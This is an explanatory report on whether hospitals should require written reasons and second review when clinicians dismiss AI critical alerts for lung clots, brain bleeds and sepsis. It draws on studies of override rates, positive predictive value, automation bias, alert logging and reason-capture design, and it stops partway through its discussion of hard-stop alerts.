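# Requiring reasons and peer review when clinicians override AI critical alerts

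## What an AI critical alert is and what counts as overriding it

An AI critical alert is an AI system's warning that a patient may have an urgent, dangerous condition, such as a clot in the lung, bleeding in the brain or the onset of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Hospitals use these alerts to see the sickest patients first. Clinicians do not have to agree with an alert, but some of their disagreements are mistakes that harm patients. To address those mistakes, a hospital can require the clinician to record a reason for dismissing the alert, and it can have a colleague re-examine the case afterwards.

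Suppose a 60-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and orders a CT scan. Within minutes, AI software flags the scan and marks a grey spot in a branch of the right pulmonary artery. The radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images, looks at the spot, decides it is blur from the patient's breathing, and reports no clot.

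At that point nobody knows who is right. If the software is right, the woman goes home with a condition that kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones, according to figures cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. If the radiologist is right, accepting the alert would have put her on blood thinners unnecessarily, with their risk of bleeding. Later events often don't settle the question. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied a large US health system that had installed such software, and only 3.8% of the 35,896 patients whose first lung scan went through it had another within 30 days.

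### Image triage and prediction

The alert in this case came from image triage software, which analyses scans as they leave the scanner and notifies the radiologist of a suspected emergency. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears such software for sale, restricts the category in its *Product Classification* to triage and notification, so the software may give no other information from its analysis of the image. Formally, then, an image alert is a request to read the scan sooner, and the diagnosis is entirely the radiologist's responsibility.

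In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, a suspected clot moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and brings up a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. A scan without a finding keeps its place and gets a grey marker. Other hospitals use alerts that don't reorder the queue, such as the brain-bleed tool that Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) describe in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, which opened a pop-up on the radiologist's workstation.

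Prediction software uses the patient's record, rather than an image, to estimate the risk of something that may not have happened yet. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic-records company Epic Systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025. The model gives every emergency and admitted patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. Each health system chooses its own threshold, and the score is not a probability (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14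 at one health system and 37 at another. Similar software monitors patients for general deterioration, for instance using hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings.

A radiologist who doubts an image alert can look at the marked spot and judge it, but a ward doctor who doubts a sepsis alert has only the patient and the chart, and may not be able to tell what raised the score. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support software, the FDA assumes that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a time-critical alert, which is one reason it regulates sepsis and stroke alerts as medical devices. Requiring a written reason for dismissing a sepsis alert therefore means asking clinicians to rebut a conclusion whose basis they may not be able to see.

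Both kinds differ from the older rule-based alerts that warn a prescriber about, for example, two drugs that interact. Those alerts apply a fixed rule that the prescriber can look up, and the FDA generally doesn't regulate them as devices when the prescriber can review their basis. Hospitals were asking for override reasons on drug warnings well before AI alerts arrived, but what they learned may apply only partly to AI alerts. Bedside monitor alarms are also distinct. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, separate them from software alerts, including those from predictive models, because the signal, the expected response and the people who configure them all differ.

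### Override, unseen alert and discordance

An override is a clinician's decision not to accept or act on an alert they have seen. The radiologist in the opening case overrode the alert. If she had never noticed it, or had received it only after signing the report, the report would read the same, but the alert would count as unseen, not overridden, because she would have made no decision about it.

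Unseen alerts are hard to count because most systems record that an alert was sent but not whether anyone saw it. The trial protocol *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a design that makes unseen alerts likely, in which the flag for a suspected clot does not move the scan up the queue and radiologists consult the AI's images at their own discretion. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used a rough proxy, the share of alerts over which a radiologist hovered the mouse pointer. One group of radiologists hovered over 8% of alerts and another over 45%. Both agreed with the AI's clot alerts 81% of the time, compared with 91% for a group whose hover rate was in between. The researchers suggest that the low-hover group was bypassing the software and the high-hover group was checking it closely. The proxy can miss alerts that were seen, since a radiologist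 can see an orange banner without moving the pointer over it.

Hospitals can easily count discordances, which are differences between the AI's output and the clinician's recorded conclusion, whatever their cause. Some discordances are overrides, some are unseen alerts, and others are neither. In an Australian audit, *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, reviewers ran AI software over 2,916 finished head CTs and found 20 that it flagged for bleeding although the report was negative. Ten were false alarms caused by image artefacts, calcium deposits and normal anatomy, and one was unclear. The other nine did show blood, but a separate report had already described the bleed in two of them, and in three the blood was expected after surgery. Neither explanation applied to the remaining four. None of the 20 was an override, because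 the software ran only after the radiologists had finished.

Clinicians and AI also disagree when a clinician diagnoses something the AI did not flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call this an override too. But these cases have no alert to which a required reason could be attached, so the narrower definition, which covers only dismissed alerts, is more practical for a hospital policy.

### Why many overrides are correct

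A false positive is an alert for a condition the patient does not have, and a false negative is a missing alert for a condition the patient has. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Aidoc's lung-clot tool, the software in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), had a reported sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9%.

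Neither figure answers the question that a radiologist faces, which is how likely this particular alert is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of an AI system's positive alerts that turn out to be correct, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Take 1,000 lung scans of which 10% show a clot, and software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each:

| | Clot present | No clot | Total |
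|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alert | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software catches 90 of the 100 clots. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 900 healthy scans, which is another 90. Half of the 180 alerts are wrong, so the positive predictive value is 50%, and a radiologist who never made a mistake would override every second alert. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

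Prevalence is the share of scanned patients who have the disease. It was 15% at the centre that Thompson and colleagues studied, which would raise the positive predictive value in the example to 61%. Clots found by chance on chest scans ordered for other reasons are much rarer, appearing in about 1% to 3% of scans. At 2% prevalence, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 16%, so clinicians would be right to override about five alerts in six.

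The share of alerts that are correct varies between tools. The brain-bleed software that Seyam and colleagues tested had a positive predictive value of 70.5%, with 157 false alarms among 3,017 scans. Old surgical and stroke damage caused 37 of them, image artefacts 31 and tumours 24. A radiologist who knows that the patient had brain surgery last month can dismiss such an alert in seconds, and the researchers found that the false alarms did not disrupt the work. Sepsis alerts are correct less often. Wong and colleagues measured positive predictive values between 13% and 26% across four health systems, so clinicians would have to assess roughly four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

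Clinicians are also good at telling false alerts from true ones, so overridden alerts are more likely to be false than alerts in general. If the radiologists in the example reject all 90 false alerts and 5 of the 90 true ones, 90 of their 95 overrides are correct. Reviews of real discordant cases have found roughly similar proportions. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that specialist reviewers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where only the AI had reported a clot. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* reports that reviewers in one British hospital trust confirmed only 11.5% of the AI's lung-clot findings that conflicted with the original report. In that study, too, the software ran only after the reports were finished, so its figure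 describes discordant findings rather than overridden alerts.

The override rate, whether high or low, is not evidence of how good or careless clinicians are. Any rule that applies to every override will mostly burden clinicians who were right to override. In the example, clinicians would have to write 95 reasons, 90 of them for correct decisions.

### What each safeguard can reach

A system that requires reasons prompts the clinician for one when she dismisses an alert or signs a report that contradicts it. If colleagues can read the reason, it is an accountable justification. If the clinician cannot continue until she answers, the prompt is a hard stop. The hope is that having to write a reason will make some clinicians look again while the patient can still benefit. In the opening case, the radiologist might write "breathing artefact", or she might return to the images, find that the neighbouring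 vessels are sharp, and change her mind.

Requiring a reason for an override works only if the clinician has seen the alert. A ward doctor who never opens a sepsis alert is never asked for a reason. In imaging, software can partly solve this problem by comparing the draft report with the AI's output when the radiologist signs, then prompting her about an alert she missed. This doesn't help when the AI result arrives after she has signed.

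In a second review, another clinician re-examines a discordant case, one where the AI and the first clinician disagree, after the first has recorded a conclusion. The disagreement triggers the review, so it does not depend on what the first clinician noticed. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes Northwell's version. Language software compares the radiologist's yes or no, entered in a required field of the report, with the report's text, and staff resolve any mismatch by hand. When the AI and the radiologist disagree, an expert decides who was right, a step called adjudication. If the expert rules against the radiologist, she or a colleague can add a dated correction, called an addendum, to the signed report.

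Second review can find errors that a required reason cannot, because it doesn't depend on a clinician having dismissed an alert. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* describes a study that ran AI software on the scans of 3,316 patients with suspected lung clots after radiologists had reported on them. The software and the radiologist disagreed about 95 patients, and re-examination found that 60 of them had clots the radiologist had not reported, most of them in the smallest branches of the arteries. No radiologist had dismissed an alert about those 60 patients.

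A required reason may change the decision within seconds, whereas second review comes hours, days or months later. A correction made a month after the scan may be more useful for the hospital's statistics than for the patient's care. Second review is also harder for sepsis, because the reviewer has no scan to re-read and usually knows how the patient fared.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

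Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA's guidance separates errors of commission, such as treating a clot that isn't there because the software flagged it, from errors of omission, such as failing to act because no alert appeared. It adds that the bias grows when clinicians have little time to weigh other information, and critical alerts nearly always leave them little time. Seyam and colleagues worried most about omission. Their software caught only 69% of subdural bleeds (between the brain and its outer covering), and a doctor who assumed that no alert meant no bleed could miss the rest.

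Alert fatigue is the opposite error, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts because there are so many and they are often irrelevant. Low positive predictive values contribute to it. Wong and colleagues concluded that hospitals using the sepsis model should suppress repeat alerts for the same patient.

A scheme that focuses on overrides can reduce wrongful dismissals but increase the acceptance of false alerts. If clinicians must type a paragraph to dismiss an alert but can accept it without explanation, some will accept alerts they doubt. This would be hard to spot from the override rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw radiologists' rejections of clot alerts fall from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, and could not say whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it. Required reasons and peer review would not expose the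 problem either, because both apply only when the clinician disagrees with the AI. When a radiologist accepts a false alert, or misses the same clot as the software, her report matches the AI's output and no review is triggered.

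## How often clinicians override, and which overrides to capture

A hospital that wants to ask for reasons or arrange second reviews needs to know how many cases to expect. The most detailed count comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, who followed lung-clot software through its first five years in one US health system. They gathered 117,063 lung scans that 389 radiologists had read at eight sites between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022, and for 53,880 scans the researchers could compare its result with the radiologist's report:

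| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI alert | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| No AI alert | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The software raised about 5,740 alerts, and radiologists reported no clot in about 940 of those cases. The average radiologist agreed with 84% of alerts and 97% of negative results. The researchers infer that radiologists accept negative results more readily than alerts, but the difference is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because radiologists find no clot on about 90% of these scans. A competent radiologist who ignored the software would still agree with well over 90% of its negative results.

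These figures count an alert as rejected whenever the report is negative, so they include alerts that radiologists never saw. Radiologists therefore knowingly overrode at most about 16% of alerts.

The rejection rate fell from 30% to 12% after the first year, then roughly levelled off. Scans from emergency departments followed the same pattern. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of alerts on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a gap that could easily be chance. These results don't support limiting a scheme to nights on the theory that tired doctors dismiss more alerts.

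### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of their alerts and others almost none. Those at the 95th percentile of rejection rates rejected about 65% at the start, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth, while the median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none.

Part of this spread is probably noise. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, which would have produced about 32 alerts, fewer than one each. Even with ten alerts, a radiologist whose long-run rejection rate is 16% has a one-in-six chance of rejecting none and a one-in-sixteen chance of rejecting four or more. A hospital that wants to compare individual clinicians should wait until each has received many more than ten alerts.

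Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of alerts and male radiologists 18.0%. The difference is statistically significant, but comparisons by experience and workload showed no clear pattern, and one significant result among several comparisons may be due to chance.

Agreement with the software was lowest among the radiologists who hovered over the fewest alerts and those who hovered over the most. This pattern does not show whether close checking makes radiologists reject more alerts or whether sceptical radiologists check more closely. A reviewer may need to discuss skipped alerts with one radiologist and distrust of the alerts with another, even if both have the same rejection rate.

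### Patients who had another scan

The researchers also looked at repeat scans for signs of whether the AI or the radiologist had been right. Only 1,375 patients, or 3.8%, had one within 30 days. Among those whose first alert the radiologist had rejected, the AI and the radiologist both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%.

Those percentages fit a group of only about 26 patients, 17 without a clot and 8 with one, so the 31% is compatible with a true figure from about 17% to 50%. Selection is a bigger problem. Patients usually return because they are still unwell, so missed clots are probably more common among them than among patients who recovered at home. Patients who died or went to another hospital are not included, and a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first. The 31% is therefore not an estimate of how often radiologists wrongly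 reject alerts.

The reverse cases are equally hard to interpret. When only the radiologist had reported a clot, the radiologist and the AI both found none on 54% of repeat scans, but blood thinners could have cleared some of those clots in the meantime.

Death rates do not provide the missing evidence. Mortality within 30 days of the first scan rose from 4.3% before the software was introduced to 5.1% afterwards, while one-year mortality stayed near 12%. The later patients may have been sicker, since the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period.

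### Learning or automation bias

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned when to trust the software or that they stopped checking it. An invented example shows why the rejection rate cannot distinguish the two. Suppose that 88 of every 100 alerts are correct:

| | Year one | Year two, if radiologists learned | Year two, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts rejected (of 12) | 11 | 11 | 3 |
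| True alerts rejected (of 88) | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| Total rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |

Radiologists who learned to tell true alerts from false ones would keep rejecting the false ones and almost stop rejecting the true ones. Radiologists who deferred to the AI would reject fewer of both, so they would miss fewer clots but treat more patients who have none.

Experiments have found both too much trust in AI and too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a simulated AI's ratings of mammograms. When the AI's rating was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false AI marks on brain scans strongly influenced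 inexperienced readers and did not influence very experienced ones, though only nine readers took part. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the radiologists in that experiment gave the AI's signals too little weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its own clinicians trust AI too much or too little.

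The rejection rate can also fall without any change in how radiologists judge alerts, if the software raises fewer false ones or if different radiologists and sites enter the data. In this health system, sites joined at different times, and the average radiologist came to read nearly twice as many of these scans each month. Radiologists reported a clot on 10.1% of scans before the software and 10.3% afterwards. That share should have risen by nearly two percentage points if they had simply begun accepting alerts that they used to reject, which suggests that something besides their judgement also changed. However, the monthly share varies between 7% and 14%, so a rise of that size could go unnoticed, and the researchers report that the software's core function stayed the same. A hospital can check for changes in the software by plotting its alert rate month by month.

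To tell learning from automation bias, a hospital needs experts to judge a random sample of alerts in each period, including accepted ones. Their judgments would provide real numbers for the table above. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, which had a reference standard for every scan, shows that such a sample can be informative. The AI alone raised 36 false alarms and radiologists working with it made only 5, so in that setting they rejected most of the false alerts.

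A hospital can also run the software silently for some clinicians to learn how often they would agree with it anyway, which can't be determined from the rejection rate alone. Penda, a primary care provider, did this in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) and measured how often visits ended with a "red" alert, the most serious kind, still unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than the silent group. Penda then reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and became concerned that clinicians were often not acting on them.

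Later diagnoses can help identify missed cases when a disease eventually becomes apparent. In the lung cancer trial *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 53 of the 558 patients with confirmed cancer had chest X-rays that the AI had marked abnormal and the radiologist had reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found the X-ray abnormal. This method suits small lung clots less well because they may dissolve without anyone learning of them.

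### What logs of clicks and viewing can show

A hospital that wants to treat overrides and unseen alerts differently has to tell them apart in its records. It needs the time at which the alert reached the clinician's screen, any click or hover on it, and the time at which the clinician signed the report:

| What the log records for a negative report | Class |
|---|---|
| The alert arrived after the clinician signed | Unseen |
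| The clinician clicked "reject", or opened the alert and then signed | Override |
| The alert arrived in time, with no click or hover | Unclear |

The unclear row is likely to be large. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the median radiologist hovered over only 32% of alerts. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived and typically signed the report about nine minutes after the alert, so many alerts came in the middle of a reading. The hover log missed alerts that radiologists saw without hovering over them. It also recorded every hover as lasting one minute, probably because of how the system stores the data, so a glance looks the same as a careful inspection.

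Logs are more useful for finding alerts that could not have influenced anyone. The fracture software in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* took about eight minutes on average, and up to 23, to return results, and emergency staff had to reopen the imaging system to see them. They might already have made their decision by then. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* describes a one-year test of stroke software in which the number of clinicians logging in tended to decline. Requiring a reason for each override would not fix late results or declining logins.

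Requiring the clinician to respond is the surest way to classify a disagreement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes German breast-screening software with a "safety net". The radiologist reads the images without AI marks. If she judges them normal but the software rates them highly suspicious, an alert appears and she must accept or reject it. Among 260,739 women, the software's score triggered the safety net 3,959 times. Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

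These radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, compared with 16% in the lung-clot study. The rates are not directly comparable because many lung-clot alerts flag obvious clots that the radiologist would have reported anyway, whereas the safety net alerted radiologists only after they had decided against cancer. Its 48% acceptance rate therefore measures how often an alert changed a radiologist's mind, which the lung-clot figures cannot. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the radiologists were right to reject the other alerts.

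Even this design missed some cases. Some radiologists read the easy cases in the AI viewer and switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer had no zoom feature. A hospital with two viewers needs to log both.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a design for software that manages chronic illness, recommends building the log of clinicians' responses into the software before the first patient. Clinicians should be able to respond with one or two clicks, because even ten seconds per recommendation is too long when dozens arrive every hour. The paper also recommends linking each rejection to what the clinician did next for that patient. For a lung-clot alert, this could be a blood thinner, a repeat scan or a discharge.

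### Which disagreements to capture

A hospital can set up its scheme to capture every discordance, only overrides, only unseen alerts, or only alerts about the most dangerous conditions.

Capturing every disagreement between the AI and the final report is the simplest option, because it requires only those two records. It also catches wrong dismissals whether or not the clinician saw the alert. At 1,400 scans a month, close to the health system's volume in 2021, the rates in the lung-clot study would produce about 24 cases a month in which only the AI found a clot and about 22 in which only the radiologist did. Northwell's disagreement rate was lower, at 2.2% of 32,501 scans, according to Iversen. A busy hospital could review all the cases at either rate, but their causes differ so much that managers could not tell from the totals alone what to fix.

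It makes sense to require a reason only when a clinician has viewed an alert and overridden it, because she has made a decision she can explain. The reasons also help to identify recurring false alerts. But this rule rewards radiologists for leaving alerts unopened, since only those who inspect an alert and disagree with it have to write a reason. If the log treats hovering over an alert as viewing it, clinicians can avoid the requirement by not hovering.

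Reviewing unseen alerts is arguably the best use of a reviewer's time, since nobody has yet weighed the AI's finding. Often a prompt to the original clinician would be enough, without involving a colleague. A cluster of unseen alerts can also reveal a technical fault, such as results that arrive too late. But capturing only unseen alerts misses cases where a radiologist looked at a real clot and dismissed it as blur from breathing. It also depends on telling seen alerts from unseen ones, which is the least reliable distinction in the log.

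Restricting the scheme to the most dangerous conditions keeps attention on cases where a few hours matter, and clinicians may accept it more easily. But it may not reduce the workload, because when a condition is rare among the scanned patients, most alerts for it are false. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a review of AI for clots in cancer patients, describes software that raised 104 alerts on routine cancer scans, 68 of them false. Doctors had not ordered those scans to look for clots, and only 1.3% of the patients had one.

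It makes sense for most hospitals to log every case where the clinician and the AI disagree, but to act on only some of them. Logging adds no work for clinicians, and without the full record a hospital could not tell whether it was acting on the right cases. Second review can start with cases where only the AI found a dangerous condition, whether or not the log shows that the clinician saw the alert. Hospitals should ask for a reason only when they can show that the clinician saw the alert and dismissed it.

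### How the threshold changes the volume

Most of this software computes a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of changing the threshold, using 15,786 chest X-rays taken in one year at a university hospital in Munich. The software raised alerts for pneumothorax (air outside the lung that can make it collapse) on 10.6% of X-rays at the developer's default threshold and on 30.5% at a lower one.

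In a sample of 200 inpatients, the lower threshold raised sensitivity from 76% to 96%, finding about five more cases but adding about 33 false alarms. In a sample of 200 outpatients, it found no additional cases, although the alert rate among all outpatients rose from 4.6% to 20.4%. Clinicians correctly reject most false alerts, so most of the added false alarms would require a written reason or a review. The lower threshold can therefore be worthwhile for inpatients but not for outpatients.

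Manufacturers often fix the threshold for alerts, but a hospital can sometimes set a separate one for review. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes US breast-screening practices that sent a mammogram to a specialist if the AI's score was above a set level and the radiologist had not recalled the patient for more tests. This applied to 16,763 of 208,891 mammograms (8.0%). The developers of the German safety net set its threshold so that it triggered on only 1.5%. The choice of threshold in effect determines how many reviewers a scheme needs.

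Reviewers can also check cases with low-confidence results. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* reports a test of brain-bleed software in which treating every result with a confidence below 60% as suspicious added 73 scans to the review list, 2.46% of the total. This would let reviewers see some scans that had raised no alert, which a rule based on rejected alerts would miss.

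Raising the threshold can also lead clinicians to miss diagnoses. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians missed more diagnoses and undertreated more patients when an AI withheld its less certain predictions than when they had no AI, possibly because they took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The AI covered several diagnoses, so the effect may be smaller for a single alert. Still, a hospital that raises its threshold to spare reviewers should warn clinicians that the absence of an alert is now weaker evidence that the patient is well.

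## Designing the requirement to give a reason

A hospital that wants reasons for overrides has to decide when the prompt appears, whether clinicians pick a reason from a list or write their own, whether they can skip it, who reads the answer and what happens next. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from rule-based alerts about drugs, tests and blood pressure. For AI alerts there is a trial-stage technical standard, some professional guidance and a pilot, but little published material on what clinicians write when asked for a reason.

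### When the prompt appears

For an imaging alert, the prompt for a reason can appear when the radiologist dismisses the alert or when she signs a report that contradicts it. At dismissal, the image is still in front of her and she has told nobody her conclusion, so she can easily change her mind. But a prompt attached to the dismiss button never reaches a radiologist who ignores the alert. It also interrupts a radiologist who does dismiss the alert while she is still reading a scan that may show other problems.

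A prompt at signing can reach all radiologists whose reports contradict the alert, but by then they may be reluctant to reconsider. The German breast-screening safety net suggests that a late prompt can still change radiologists' minds, although they did not have to explain a rejection. A signing prompt also depends on software interpreting the report correctly. If the software misreads "no new bleeding" as "no bleeding", a radiologist who agreed with the AI has to explain a disagreement that never happened. A required yes-or-no field, like Northwell's, reduces that risk.

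The two moments can also be combined. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes rule-based alerts shown to primary care doctors in Chicago about opioids, risky drug combinations in older patients, and unnecessary tests. The first prompt encouraged the doctor to cancel the order and warned that going ahead would require a justification. The second collected the justification when the doctor signed the order. No doctor complained to the help desk, which is mildly encouraging, though busy doctors may not bother to complain.

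A prompt can also come too early, since doctors who have not yet examined the patient can hardly give a clinical reason for disagreeing. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule-based alert that recommended treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, because no other step was common to every doctor's routine and still allowed them to prescribe. One doctor responded "Never met him yet. This field is too early." Another wrote "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT", using the record system's term for an alert.

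When an AI result arrives after the radiologist has finished, she needs a notice of the new result rather than a request for a reason. Sergey Morozov, a consultant on imaging AI, raised the problem of late results at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, according to DI Europe's *AI after deployment* (2026). In a consultation draft, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists suggests that the radiologist may want to review the images and amend the report after a late result. The College also warns of anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to a conclusion already reached.

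For imaging, a prompt when the radiologist signs the report is the better default, provided that she doesn't have to repeat a reason she gave while reading. If the log has no record of her opening the alert, the prompt should first display the marked image and ask for a reason only if she still disagrees.

### Pick-list or free text

A pick-list takes one click and produces answers that a hospital can count. Its weakness is that clinicians can only report the reasons its designers thought of. The kidney-disease alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%). They could also postpone it:

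| Doctor's choice | Times chosen | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.7% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 15.1% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 14.4% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 0.9% |
| Other | 81 | 6.5% |
| Remind me next visit (no reason needed) | 182 | 14.6% |

The list of override reasons was too limited to support Samal and colleagues' conclusion that the doctors had understood the recommendation and had clinically appropriate reasons to wait. Every reason on it except "other" was a promise to do something later, so any doctor in a hurry would have produced the same pattern. Promises made up 89% of the recorded reasons. A hospital could check whether the doctor did repeat the measurement, but "will review chart" is true of almost any patient and doesn't show whether the alert was wrong.

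The 98 comments doctors typed were often more useful. "Angioedema to ACE!" refers to a dangerous swelling after the type of drug the alert recommended. "Does not have CKD" contradicts the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease that triggered the alert, and "Not PCP" means the alert went to someone other than the patient's primary care physician. A hospital could use each of these comments to correct a problem, though others, such as "x", contain no useful information.

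Reasons recorded through large pick-list schemes can lose their meaning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed 101,492 rule-based drug-allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. Three reasons accounted for 87% of the recorded answers: "Interaction noted, will take precautions", "Chart Review: No action" and "Essential therapy, will take precautions". Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expected the alert and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

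The researchers also compared the alerts with records of the drugs that patients had received. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Yet prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" only 0.4% of the time. Earlier doses do not prove that the allergy entry was wrong, because a patient may have put up with itching to get pain relief. But many prescribers probably overrode the alert because the patient had already tolerated the drug, and none of the nine most common reasons covered that. The comparison is indirect, since the researchers did not check each recorded reason against the patient's chart. It still suggests that a hospital that read only the reasons would have missed the most useful fact about these alerts, which is that most of the patients had taken the drug before.

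Free text lets clinicians give reasons that a list of options leaves out, but they write very little. The 560 justifications that Brown and colleagues collected averaged 29 characters, about the length of "tolerated in past, short course", which was one of them. Most gave a diagnosis or symptom, some context such as failed alternatives, or a note that the doctor had talked to the patient. Some were a single word, such as "anxiety" or "discussed". One of the fullest, for a prostate cancer test in an older man, mentioned bone pain, an earlier raised result that the patient had refused to follow up, and the possibility that cancer had spread.

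Three physicians rated whether each justification described an appropriate decision, and were uncertain about 65% of them. They had to discuss 70% of the justifications to agree on a rating. They saw only the text and not the rest of the visit record, so their ratings measure how much a short note conveys, not how well the doctors prescribed. Any reviewer who works from a spreadsheet of override reasons will have the same difficulty judging decisions without the visit record.

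Reasons for rejecting AI imaging alerts are easier to check because they can refer to the marked spot. If the reason given is "artefact", a reviewer can open the same image and look for one. Checking "anxiety" requires the patient or the notes. A list of reasons for overriding sepsis alerts would need ones that a reviewer can check in the chart, such as another explanation for a fast heart rate.

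A sensible way to build the list of reasons is to collect free text for the first few weeks, then turn the common, checkable answers into codes. Brown and colleagues recommend reading free-text reasons, especially when an alert is new, because good reasons show which patients the alert should have excluded. The coded list still needs a free-text option, so that clinicians whose reason is missing don't have to choose a false one.

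### Optional prompt or hard stop

As a compromise, the Chicago pilots let a doctor go ahead with the order and leave the box blank, but then added a line beginning "No justification was given" to the visit record, where colleagues would see it. Doctors wrote a reason in 64% of cases overall, with 76% for the opioid alerts, 42% for the drug combinations and 21% for the unnecessary tests. The missing reasons make the collected ones hard to interpret. A doctor may leave the box blank because she has no good reason or because the alert was too silly to answer.

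A hard stop closes that gap, but some clinicians will use any remaining option that lets them avoid giving a reason. Doctors had to accept the kidney-disease alert, give a reason for overriding it or choose "remind me next visit", which required no reason. They chose the reminder for about one alert in seven, and in 18 cases postponed the alert again at later visits. Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors valued the reminder and others used it as a workaround.

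Hard stops can also lead clinicians to click the wrong option. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which doctors appeared to have ordered a drug by mistake from within the alert. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a medication list and told the doctor that it had never been part of the treatment. Similarly, a radiologist could accept a false brain-bleed flag to get past the prompt, which would put a bleed into the patient's record.

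Making an alert harder to override can delay care. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) noted in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* that decision support had produced modest results because prescribers seldom responded to alerts. In another trial, Strom's team tested a stricter alert with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert concerned the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and so raises the risk of bleeding. Clinicians in the control group saw a warning they could easily override. Those in the other group could not continue without calling the pharmacy, according to the medical news site HCPLive.

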